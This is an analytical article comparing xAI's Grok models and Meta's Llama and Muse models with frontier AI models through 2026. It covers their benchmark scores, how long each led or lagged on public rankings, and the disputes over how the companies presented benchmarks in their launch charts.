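xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the company said it had trained the model alongside Cursor. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) supports the comparison with Opus. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher, and Opus 4.8 was just two points ahead a week later. On the ECI, by contrast, Grok 4.5 scored about a point less than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months before.

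Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54 and reported that it was 16 points better than Grok 4.3, which implies a score of 38 for Grok 4.3 on the same tests. Grok 4.3 had scored 53 in April, but on an earlier version of the tests, so comparing 54 with 53 understates the improvement.

The improvement was especially clear in coding. Paired with xAI's own programming tool, Grok 4.5 scored 76 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, level with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tool and just below Fable 5 in Anthropic's. It cost about $2.50 a task, compared with about $5 for GPT-5.5 and nearly $12 for Fable 5. According to Musk, Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. Artificial Analysis found that it recalled more facts but was also more confident when it was wrong. Its accuracy on the test of factual recall rose from 35% to 52%, and its hallucination rate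 from 25% to 54%.

Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later, on 12 August. xAI attributed the improvement largely to longer training, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Claude Opus 5 (63) and Fable 5 (62).

The apparent jump from 54 to 61 overstates the progress. Artificial Analysis put the gain over Grok 4.5 at five points, so Grok 4.5's score must have risen to 56. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had also gained two points each since July. The gain over Grok 4.3 is more impressive, at 23 points in under four months.

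These rankings also give matched-score lags on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.5 was the oldest of the three models that beat Grok 4.5, and Fable 5 was the oldest that matched or beat Grok 4.6. For Grok 4.3, the first match was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53 in February, apparently on the same version of the index.

| Model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index (months) | Lag on the ECI (months) |
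|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.2 |

xAI was getting closer to the frontier on both indices, but it was about three times as far behind on the ECI. Random error can't easily explain that. On the ECI, Grok 4.6's interval runs from 154.5 to 158.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 158.7 to 164.4, so the two don't overlap. Grok 4.6 instead scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

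The indexes most likely differ on Grok 4.6 because they cover different kinds of work. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 did best on agentic tasks, which take many steps and require tools such as a terminal or a browser. Only Opus 5 beat it on GDPval-AA. It scored 50.7% in a simulated customer-service job at a bank, half a percentage point below the best result. The ECI draws on a wider range of tests, and Grok 4.6 may be weaker on the others.

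Some of the tests may also have become too easy to separate the best models. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, in line with the leaders. On the much harder version 4.0, xAI reported scores of 20.3% for Grok 4.6 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this difference may come from reasoning effort, because xAI used the highest setting for Sol but not for Grok 4.6. Still, a gap that large makes it unlikely that the two models are equally capable.

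On 7 September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 of its index, which switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its page for Grok 4.6 has since listed a score of 31 instead of 61, presumably because of this and other changes to the tests. Other models' scores fell too, so the drop alone isn't evidence that Grok 4.6 lost ground. But the page also gives a median of 43 for models at a similar price, which suggests that Grok 4.6 was no longer competitive even among those.

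### Grok 4.7

In August Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive within three to four weeks and would "exceed all current models", as Axios reported. It arrived after almost six weeks, on 21 September. xAI had built it on a new, larger base model, meaning the version of a model that comes out of the first phase of training, and had trained it for longer on harder tasks. The figures in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) show a large improvement on Grok 4.6, but they don't bear out the prediction:

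| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (long coding tasks) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office work, Elo) | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
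| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 trailed Fable 5.1 on four of the seven tests. It also trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on two of them, and Sol was already on sale when Musk made the prediction. These are the company's own results, and a company can choose which tests to publish. One of the tests, CursorBench, comes from Cursor, which SpaceX now owns (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Grok 4.7's losses are therefore more convincing than its wins. The 20-point deficit on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the clearest sign that it had not reached the frontier in agentic coding.

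xAI made a better case on price. It charged $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of input and $6 per million of output, while Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. On CursorBench, Grok 4.7 cost an average of $4.69 a task, less than either Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Deutscher.

But Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model by then. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis had already placed GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1 at the top of its index. xAI left Astra out of its main table and included it only in some charts, which showed Grok 4.7 well ahead of Astra on GDPval (1,695 points to 1,542) but behind it on EEBench.

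Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's Sol scored less than a point apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, so a rough estimate is that xAI reached that level about two and a half months later. The lag may be longer, because an older model that isn't in the table could have reached that level before Sol.

xAI's position then weakened as its rivals released new models. The leading labs held the top six places when version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out on 27 October, so Grok 4.7 can't have ranked higher than seventh. That was almost eleven weeks after Grok 4.6 had drawn level with OpenAI's best model. The three models at the top of the index on 18 November had all come out since Grok 4.7.

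## When did Grok models lead, and for how long?

Grok models came first overall on a major ranking three times in 2025, twice on the Arena and once on the Artificial Analysis index. The Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is a public leaderboard that rates models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. No Grok model with an ECI score has ever led the ECI.

| | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking |
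|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Arena | Artificial Analysis index | Arena |
| First place from | 18 February 2025 | 9 July 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Score | 1,402 | 73 | 1,483 |
| Runner-up | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1,385 | o3-pro, 71 | Grok 4.1 without thinking, 1,465 |
| Margin | 17 points | 2 points | 18 points |
| Ended by | GPT-4.5 (3 March), then Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March) | GPT-5 (7 August) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |
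| Length | 13 days alone, then up to 22 days shared | 29 days | about 1 day |

### Grok 3, February 2025

xAI entered an early version of Grok 3 in the Arena under the codename "chocolate". On 18 February 2025 the Arena announced that it was the first model to score above 1,400 and that it ranked first in every category, according to Latin Times' *Grok 3 has better reasoning* (2025). Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI* gives the scores it had to beat: 1,385 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1,377 for GPT-4o and 1,353 for o1. The 17-point margin over Gemini was small. It means that voters would be expected to prefer Grok 3's answer about 52% of the time.

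Early testers also thought highly of the model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried it for about two hours and judged that, with its reasoning mode on, it was roughly as good as o1-pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Grok 3 held first place alone for 13 days. Sharma (2025) reported in *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!* that GPT-4.5 had taken the lead by 3 March, based on about 3,200 votes. But a newer version of Grok 3 joined the leaderboard at about the same time and tied for first overall, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. The Arena allows ties when the margins of error overlap.

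Gemini 2.5 Pro ended the tie on 25 March with a lead of about 40 points. In Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI*, Nathan Lambert called this the second-biggest jump by a new leader in the Arena's history and said new leaders are normally "barely ahead". *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* later listed Gemini at 1,437, an updated GPT-4o at 1,406 and Grok 3 third at 1,402.

OpenAI's o1 led the ECI throughout Grok 3's time at the top of the Arena. Its lead began on 17 December 2024 and lasted until Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. In Epoch AI's August table, o1 has 142.74 points and Grok 3 has 139.06. GPT-4.5, which overtook Grok 3 in the Arena, is below it on the ECI, with 137.60.

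Epoch AI's score may understate how capable Grok 3 was, because it probably describes the model without its reasoning mode. The smaller Grok 3 mini, which has scores with reasoning switched on, reached 141.05, still below o1.

### The dispute over Grok 3's launch charts

xAI also claimed to beat its rivals on benchmarks, and here the evidence was weaker. Its launch post, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported 93.3% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students whose questions had come out only a week before. xAI got that figure with a method called "cons@64", or consensus at 64. The model tries each problem 64 times, and its most common answer counts as its final one.

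This can raise a score a lot. For example, a model might solve a problem in 40% of its attempts and otherwise give a variety of wrong answers, none of them more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but over 64 attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, so the model gets full marks.

OpenAI's o3-mini had no such help in the comparison. An OpenAI employee pointed out that xAI was setting its consensus scores against a single-attempt score, as Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reported:

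| Score on AIME 2025 | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6% | not in the comparison |

With one attempt each, Grok 3 was 9.3 points behind o3-mini, unlike in xAI's chart, where it was 6.7 points ahead. xAI's smaller model also did better than Grok 3 with one attempt each.

xAI did disclose the method in its post, and a consensus score is useful to anyone willing to pay for 64 attempts. The fault was in giving only one side the extra attempts. The figure also stayed in circulation. A month later R&D World set Grok 3's 93.3% beside Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86.7%, noting that Grok had had multiple attempts and Gemini one. On single attempts Gemini was more than nine points ahead.

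A second complaint was that xAI had left OpenAI's o3 out of a chart in its livestream. *Go Grok Yourself* recounts that one user added the missing numbers. This complaint is less convincing, because OpenAI had announced o3 in December but did not release it until 16 April, so xAI had no reason to include it in a chart of models that people could use.

xAI's comparison of models without reasoning looks stronger. Grok 3 had the best score on seven of the eight tests and lost only SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, to Gemini 2.0, by 43.6% to 44.3%. But its winning 75.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was lower than the 77% that o3-mini, a reasoning model, had already achieved. None of this affects the Arena result, which came from votes.

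### Grok 4, July 2025

Grok 4 has the best claim to a real lead because two independent testers ranked it first. Artificial Analysis gave it 73 points, against 70 each for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 for Claude Opus 4, according to Notebookcheck. *Grok 4 is at the forefront of this field* reported that OpenAI's o3-pro came closest, with 71. Grok 4 also led Artificial Analysis's separate rankings for coding and mathematics, according to 42neurons' *Grok 4 tops Artificial Analysis intelligence index*.

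The other tester was ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it. xAI asked the organisation to test Grok 4, and the model scored 15.9%. The previous best was about 8%, from Claude Opus 4. ARC Prize regards scores below 10% as noisy, and Grok 4 was the first publicly available model to score above that threshold. Nearly doubling the record is much more impressive than a two-point lead on an index, though ARC-AGI-2 covers only one kind of puzzle.

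Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported xAI's claim to the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very advanced problems, but this record needs more qualification. The 44.4% score came from Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model on the same problem and cost $300 a month. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 18.8% in March, using a single copy and no search or other tools.

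This resembles the Grok 3 dispute, since part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports Musk's claim that Grok's agents compare notes rather than simply vote. That may make the method better than a consensus score, but comparing it with a single model is still unfair. The Heavy version was at least on sale, so its result counts as a record for a commercial product.

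Other assessments were less enthusiastic. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that Grok 4 scored 88% on several mathematics competitions combined, compared with 85% for the previous best models, and called this "a small step forward". In *Grok 4 Various Things*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model "okay" and its benchmark results misleading.

Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on the ECI but did not take the lead. Both models have 147.10 points in the August table, while o3-pro, which OpenAI also had by July, has 148.04. Grok 4 came out 84 days after o3. The delay is 201 days if counted from the announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024, although the version that OpenAI released in April may have differed from the one it announced.

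The 0.94-point difference between Grok 4 and o3-pro is too small to show which was better. Epoch AI's intervals, 144.7 to 153.7 for Grok 4 and 145.4 to 155.2 for o3-pro, largely overlap. Grok 4 may have been the most capable model available that July, as the Artificial Analysis index indicated, but the ECI doesn't support that conclusion.

GPT-5 ended Grok 4's lead on the Artificial Analysis index on 7 August. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of the index, which dropped three tests, including LiveCodeBench, a coding test on which Grok 4 had ranked first. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the change as a move towards harder, more practical work.

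### Grok 4.1, November 2025

xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November after quietly serving it to some users for two weeks, according to TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok 4.1 across Grok and X apps* (2025). In blind tests during that period, users preferred it to the previous Grok model 65% of the time. It went straight to the top of the Arena's text leaderboard. The thinking version had 1,483 points, and the version that answers without thinking first came second, as Analytics India Magazine's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4.1 Is the Best AI Model on LMArena Text* reported. With 1,465 points for the second version, the thinking model must have been at least 18 points ahead of every rival company.

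Grok 4.1's lead lasted about a day. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that Grok 4.1 joined the text leaderboard on 17 November and Gemini 3 Pro joined on 18 November. The changelog doesn't give ranks, so Gemini may have reached first place slightly later. The lead lasted eight days at most, because Grok 4.1 Thinking was second by 25 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'* (2025).

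xAI lost first place because Google released a higher-rated model. Grok 4.1's own score fell by only two points that week, to 1,481.

Some websites make the lead look longer than it was. LLM Stats' *LMArena Text Leaderboard* lists Grok 4.1 Thinking as the current leader, but its copy of the ranking contains only two models, both versions of Grok 4.1.

Grok 4.1 also came first on Arena Expert, a leaderboard that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of users' prompts, but it was effectively tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok scored 1,510 and Claude 1,509, according to AIgazine's *Grok 4.1 takes number 1 spot on Arena Expert leaderboard*. Grok's score was still preliminary, which means that the model had been tested anonymously but had not yet collected enough votes since its public release. Google's entry was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the ranking did not include Grok's newest competitor.

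### Did Grok lead again in 2026?

Musk predicted on 25 November that Grok would be first in the Arena by January. xAI was still second in March, and no Grok model appears to have come first overall on any of the three rankings in 2026.

Judging by the scores that Artificial Analysis published on 17 July, Grok 4.5 fell from fourth place on the company's index to seventh or lower within nine days because two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed it. Grok 4.6 came closest to first place, trailing by two points in August.

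Grok models had the best score on some tests in xAI's launch tables. The launch page for Grok 4.6 compared four models on ten benchmarks. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) counted seven on which rivals had the best score, which leaves three for xAI. Grok 4.7 came first on two of the seven tests in its launch table, which left out GPT-6 Astra. Coming first among four selected models is weak evidence that a model had the best score of any model on that benchmark.

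### How long does a lead usually last?

No Grok model took the lead on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026. The lead changed 17 times in that period, each time to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. o1 (98 days) and o1-mini (96 days) held the longest of these leads. The median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks.

All three Grok leads were shorter than seven weeks, the median lead in Epoch AI's count, but only Grok 4.1's one-day lead was unusually short. Gemini 3 Pro led the ECI for 23 days before GPT-5.2 Pro replaced it, less time than Grok 4 spent at the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

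The comparison is rough because Epoch AI calculates past leads from its latest scores, while the Arena and Artificial Analysis rankings show the standings at the time. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. A stricter rule would make several of its leads longer.

A weakness of Grok's leads is that they rested largely on one ranking at a time. Grok 3 led in the Arena but trailed o1 by more than three points on the ECI, and Grok 4 led one index but only matched a three-month-old model on the other. The main exception is Grok 4's result on ARC-AGI-2, which independently supported the claim that xAI was ahead in at least one respect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, took first place in the Arena and on the ECI at the same time.

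Timing also helped, because xAI released each of the three models shortly before a rival replaced an ageing one. GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok 3, GPT-5 29 days after Grok 4, and Gemini 3 Pro the day after Grok 4.1. Those intervals are too short for the rivals to have built their models in response, so the models must already have been well into development when Grok took the lead. If xAI had released Grok 4 a month later, or Grok 4.1 two days later, neither would have come first.

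## How far behind has Meta been?

Meta was about one month behind the frontier in July 2024 and almost 19 months behind in early April 2026. By October 2026 it was again within about a month, but that figure comes from a different index and from a model that only subscribers to one Meta product could use. xAI's lag varied much less.

The ECI columns below use the same Epoch AI data as the table of Grok models and cover models up to Muse Spark 1.1. Lags are in months, and the model in brackets is the first that scored at least as high. The Artificial Analysis scores come from several versions of that index, so each score is comparable only with the best rival's score in the same row.

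| Model | Date | ECI | Matched-score lag (ECI) | Trend-converted lag (ECI) | Artificial Analysis score (best rival) | Matched-score lag (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 128.97 | 1.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.9 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 Apr 2025 | 133.03 | 6.7 (o1-mini) | 9.9 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick, a year later | 7 Apr 2026 | 133.03 | 18.8 (o1-mini) | 21.9 | 18 (57) | – |
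| Muse Spark | 8 Apr 2026 | 152.56 | 4.6 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.1 | 52 (57) | 2.0 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 Jul 2026 | 154.33 | 6.9 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 7.0 | 51 (60) | 4.1 (GPT-5.4) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 Aug 2026 | – | – | – | 54 (61) | 3.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 Sep 2026 | – | – | – | 61 (66) | 2.8 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Muse Wonder | 12 Oct 2026 | – | – | – | 44 (58) | between 1 and 4 |
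| Muse Wonder Full | 12 Oct 2026 | – | – | – | 56 (58) | about 1 at most |

### Llama 3.1 and its three different lags

Meta's earlier Llama models trailed OpenAI's models by more than a year. The largest version of Llama 2 scored 113.57 on the ECI in July 2023, a level OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had passed 16 months earlier. Llama 3 scored 122.56 in April 2024, which put it 13 months behind GPT-4. Three months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 2.8 points higher than the original GPT-4 and was the first Llama model to beat it.

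There are at least three estimates of how far behind Llama 3.1 was. TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that Llama 3.1 matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months later. The fitted line used for each developer's range gives five months, and the table above gives 1.1 months.

The 16-month figure measures how long it took before anyone could download a model as good as GPT-4, which is different from how far behind Meta was. Epoch AI was studying that delay, and concluded that open models were about a year behind closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found a similar delay using WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, on which Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to reproduce GPT-4's capability. But Llama 3.1 scored higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, and counting from GPT-4 ignores that improvement. Including it changes the estimate a lot because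 the frontier had hardly moved for a year. A model released the same day as Llama 3.1 with exactly GPT-4's score would have been 16.3 months behind. If it had scored a third of a point higher, the earliest model to match it would have been Claude 3 Opus, and it would have been 4.8 months behind.

A different problem with the five-month figure is that more than three of those months are the gap between the line and the best model anyone had released. Llama 3.1 had 127.72 points in Epoch AI's data from about the time of that calculation. At 1.25 points a month, five months is a little over six points, so the line must have stood at about 134 in July 2024. The best released model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 130, about four points below the line.

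The best estimate of how far Meta trailed the best model on sale is therefore 1.1 months, but it's very uncertain. With Llama 3.1's older score of 127.72, the first model to match it is GPT-4o, and the lag is 2.3 months. The 90% confidence interval in the newer data runs from 124.67, which would make Llama 3.1 no better than GPT-4 and 16 months late, to 130.76, which would make it the best model in the world.

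### Llama 4 and the year without a new model

Llama 4 Maverick scored only four points higher than Llama 3.1. The frontier rose by almost 15 points in the same eight and a half months, largely because of reasoning models, and Maverick was not one. This explains much of the gap in points, since Maverick was 11.6 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro but 4.6 behind GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning. It explains less of the delay, because even among models without reasoning, the first to match Maverick was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 5.4 months before it.

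Meta had also lost its lead among open-weight developers. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored practically the same as Maverick, released in April 2025. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, scored almost seven points higher than Maverick.

Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers, according to *Life After Llama*, and there was a separate dispute about the model's Arena ranking. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the company Wang co-founded, and then offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

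None of this produced a better public model until April 2026. By then the frontier was 25.5 points above Maverick, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The fitted line put Meta 19.5 months behind in February, when the line's data apparently end. Extending the line puts Meta about 21 months behind just before the next release.

The release of 8 April cut Meta's lag by 14 months in a day, which is good evidence that its researchers had not been 19 months behind.

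### Muse Spark

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) announced that "Meta is back in the AI race". The model scored 52, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick and 13 for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, both at 57, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 53, scored higher. The 34-point gain over Maverick slightly overstates Meta's progress, because Muse Spark reasons before answering and Maverick does not. The time lag is a more useful measure. Opus 4.6 had reached Muse Spark's level two months earlier, and GPT-5.2, the leader in January, had scored just below it.

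Muse Spark is further behind on Epoch AI's ECI, at 4.6 months. Older runs of the index gave 3.9 and 2.0 months, so two to five months is a fair range.

Muse Spark was Meta's first frontier model without downloadable weights. *Life After Llama* reported that Meta said little about how it had built the model, but claimed that its new methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. If that is right, the year of rebuilding delayed a release but also made Meta's training more efficient.

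The model's results were uneven. It came second on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, with 80.5%. Meta also reported that it had the best results on CharXiv Reasoning, which tests the reading of charts, and on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions. More than 1,000 physicians helped prepare its health training data. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, however, it scored 47, ten points below GPT-5.4. On GDPval-AA, the test of professional work, it had 1,427 Elo points to GPT-5.4's 1,676, so it would be expected to win about one in five comparisons between the two.

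### Three updates in five months

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports a gain of eight points in three months, from 43 for the original Muse Spark to 51 for Muse Spark 1.1 in July. The original had scored 52 in April, but Artificial Analysis then changed the tests, and 43 is its score on the new ones.

Meta's lag still grew on both indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, Muse Spark 1.1 matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March, so it was 4.1 months behind. On the ECI, it gained only 1.8 points on its predecessor while the frontier gained 3.9, and its lag was 6.9 months. The two results can be reconciled, because the top of its ECI interval, 156.59, would also put it 4.1 months behind. The bottom would put it 7.7 months behind.

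xAI was in almost the same position that week. Grok 4.5, released a day earlier, scored 0.4 points less than Muse Spark 1.1 on the ECI and was also 6.9 months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index it was three points ahead of Meta's model.

The next two updates came about four weeks apart. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gave the August version 54 points, one less than GPT-5.5 and seven less than Claude Opus 5, then the leader. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported 61 for the standard version and 62 for one with a higher reasoning setting, which only Meta's partners could use. Version 1.2's score had meanwhile risen from 54 to 57, so the gain over it was four or five points.

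Muse Spark 1.3 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis's headline, "Meta reaches the frontier", was generous. Claude Fable 5.1 had 66 points, and Fable 5 had been at 62 since June, so both versions of Meta's model were 2.8 months behind. Meta was following more quickly, however. Its lag on this index fell from 4.1 months to 2.8 in eight weeks, and frequent updates gave the lag little time to grow between releases.

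### What Meta claimed for Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results in agentic work, memory and coding. The company trained the models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre, and started from larger base models than those behind Muse Spark.

Meta uses "Active Memory" for the claimed ability to remember details about a user across conversations and bring them up when they matter. "Active Focus" is the claimed ability to persist with a difficult job, try other approaches when one fails, and check with the user before important steps. Meta tested Active Focus with FocusBench and with SWE-Marathon, which consists of long software projects.

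The memory claim rests on weak evidence. Meta reported a MemoryBench score of 85.6 for its own model and about 81.5 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026). MemoryBench is Meta's own test, and Meta's description omits the number of questions. If the scores are percentages, luck could easily explain a four-point lead on 200 questions but would be an unlikely explanation on 2,000.

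The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by software, ran its own memory test but couldn't get access to Muse Wonder under its privacy settings. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models each answered all 24 questions correctly. The test was too easy to rank them, so it isn't evidence for or against Meta's chart.

Meta also argued that Muse Wonder Full is more versatile than its benchmark scores suggest. It ran the model and Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort, and plotted their scores on the kinds of task it had trained them for against their scores on other kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark's results would predict. Meta plausibly attributes this to the larger base model. Both models are Meta's own, so the comparison shows progress within the company but not whether Meta gained on other labs. If Muse Spark 1.3 was comparatively weak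 on unfamiliar tasks, its level score with GPT-5.6 Sol may also have overstated how close Meta was in September.

### How far behind was Muse Wonder?

Muse Wonder Full's independent scores at launch were good. It scored 56 points on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*).

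With Muse Wonder Full, Meta was at most 33 days behind. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on the index on 9 September. Since Astra scored only 53 points on the version used in October, no model available on 9 September could have matched Muse Wonder Full. The two Claude models that did must have come out later. This lag is as short as Llama 3.1's on the ECI, and the shortest for any Muse model on either index.

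At launch, however, only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, could use Muse Wonder Full. Developers building on Meta's API had to use the ordinary Muse Wonder.

Two weeks later, neither Meta model was among the top six on version 5 of the index, although Muse Wonder Full had been ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the previous version. By November the ordinary Muse Wonder had 44 points at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

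The first rival to match those 44 points is hard to identify. The website Globaia, which charts AI progress, stopped using the index because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. We can still set rough limits:

- **At least one month.** Gemini 4 Argon was in sixth place on version 5, ahead of both Meta models, and GPT-6 Astra was seven points ahead of Argon. Astra had been on the index since 9 September at the latest, 33 days before Muse Wonder.
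- **Probably no more than four months.** Fable 5, from 9 June, was the first model to match Muse Spark 1.3. A model that matches the stronger Muse Wonder should also match Muse Spark 1.3, so the first match is unlikely to be older than Fable 5. This limit is less secure, because the new tests could have reordered the older models.

The leaders have widened their lead over Meta since October. In November, Gemini 4 Neon ranked third with 61 points, so the two models above it, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at least 17 points ahead of Muse Wonder.

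The ECI frontier also jumped to 174 with Fable 5.2, according to Globaia. That is 11.5 points above Fable 5's score in June, a gain that would take almost ten months at the usual rate but took about five. At the usual rate, a Meta model would need about 167 points to be six months behind Fable 5.2, almost 13 more than Muse Spark 1.1 scored in July.

### Where Meta was strong and weak

Price was Meta's most consistent strength until Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis estimated that Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 for each task in its index, compared with $0.89 for GPT-5.4, which had the same score. Part of the saving came from shorter reasoning, but most came from Meta's low prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Muse Spark 1.3 was still much cheaper than its equal, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $0.55 a task compared with $0.95, but the discount had shrunk from 71% to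 42%.

Muse Wonder's input price of $4 per million tokens is more than three times Muse Spark's, and in November the model cost $6.95 a task on the harder tests of version 5. Meta then offered a separate, cheaper model, Muse Ember, which scored 36 at $0.14 a task. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same score and cost almost three times as much. Artificial Analysis' page for *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* also shows a score of 36. If that figure is from version 5, Meta took about two months to offer the performance of its best September model at a very low price.

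Agentic work went from a weakness to a relative strength for Meta over the summer. On the second version of GDPval-AA, its score rose from 1,144 for the original Muse Spark to 1,631 for version 1.2, which ranked fifth among all models. The partners-only version of Muse Spark 1.3 then came first in the simulated bank job with 52%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, both at 51%.

Meta's models also improved at coding but remained behind. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 69 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, compared with 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Meta Sparks A Price War* placed the model in "the middle of the pack" for agentic coding. Muse Spark 1.3 reached 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by then that test no longer separated the best models well. Results are mixed among cheap models. Muse Ember beat Claude Haiku 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (40.9% to 32.8%) but lost to it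 on FrontierCode 2.0 (27.2% to 34.9%).

Factual knowledge is the clearest weakness, and the headline scores partly hide it. Artificial Analysis' test of recall, AA-Omniscience, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores questions that a model declines to answer. Meta's score on it rose from 4 to 18 and then 22 between April and August, while the share of questions answered correctly fell:

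| | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| Correct answers | 45% | 41% | 38% |
| Hallucination rate | 73% | 38% | 28% |

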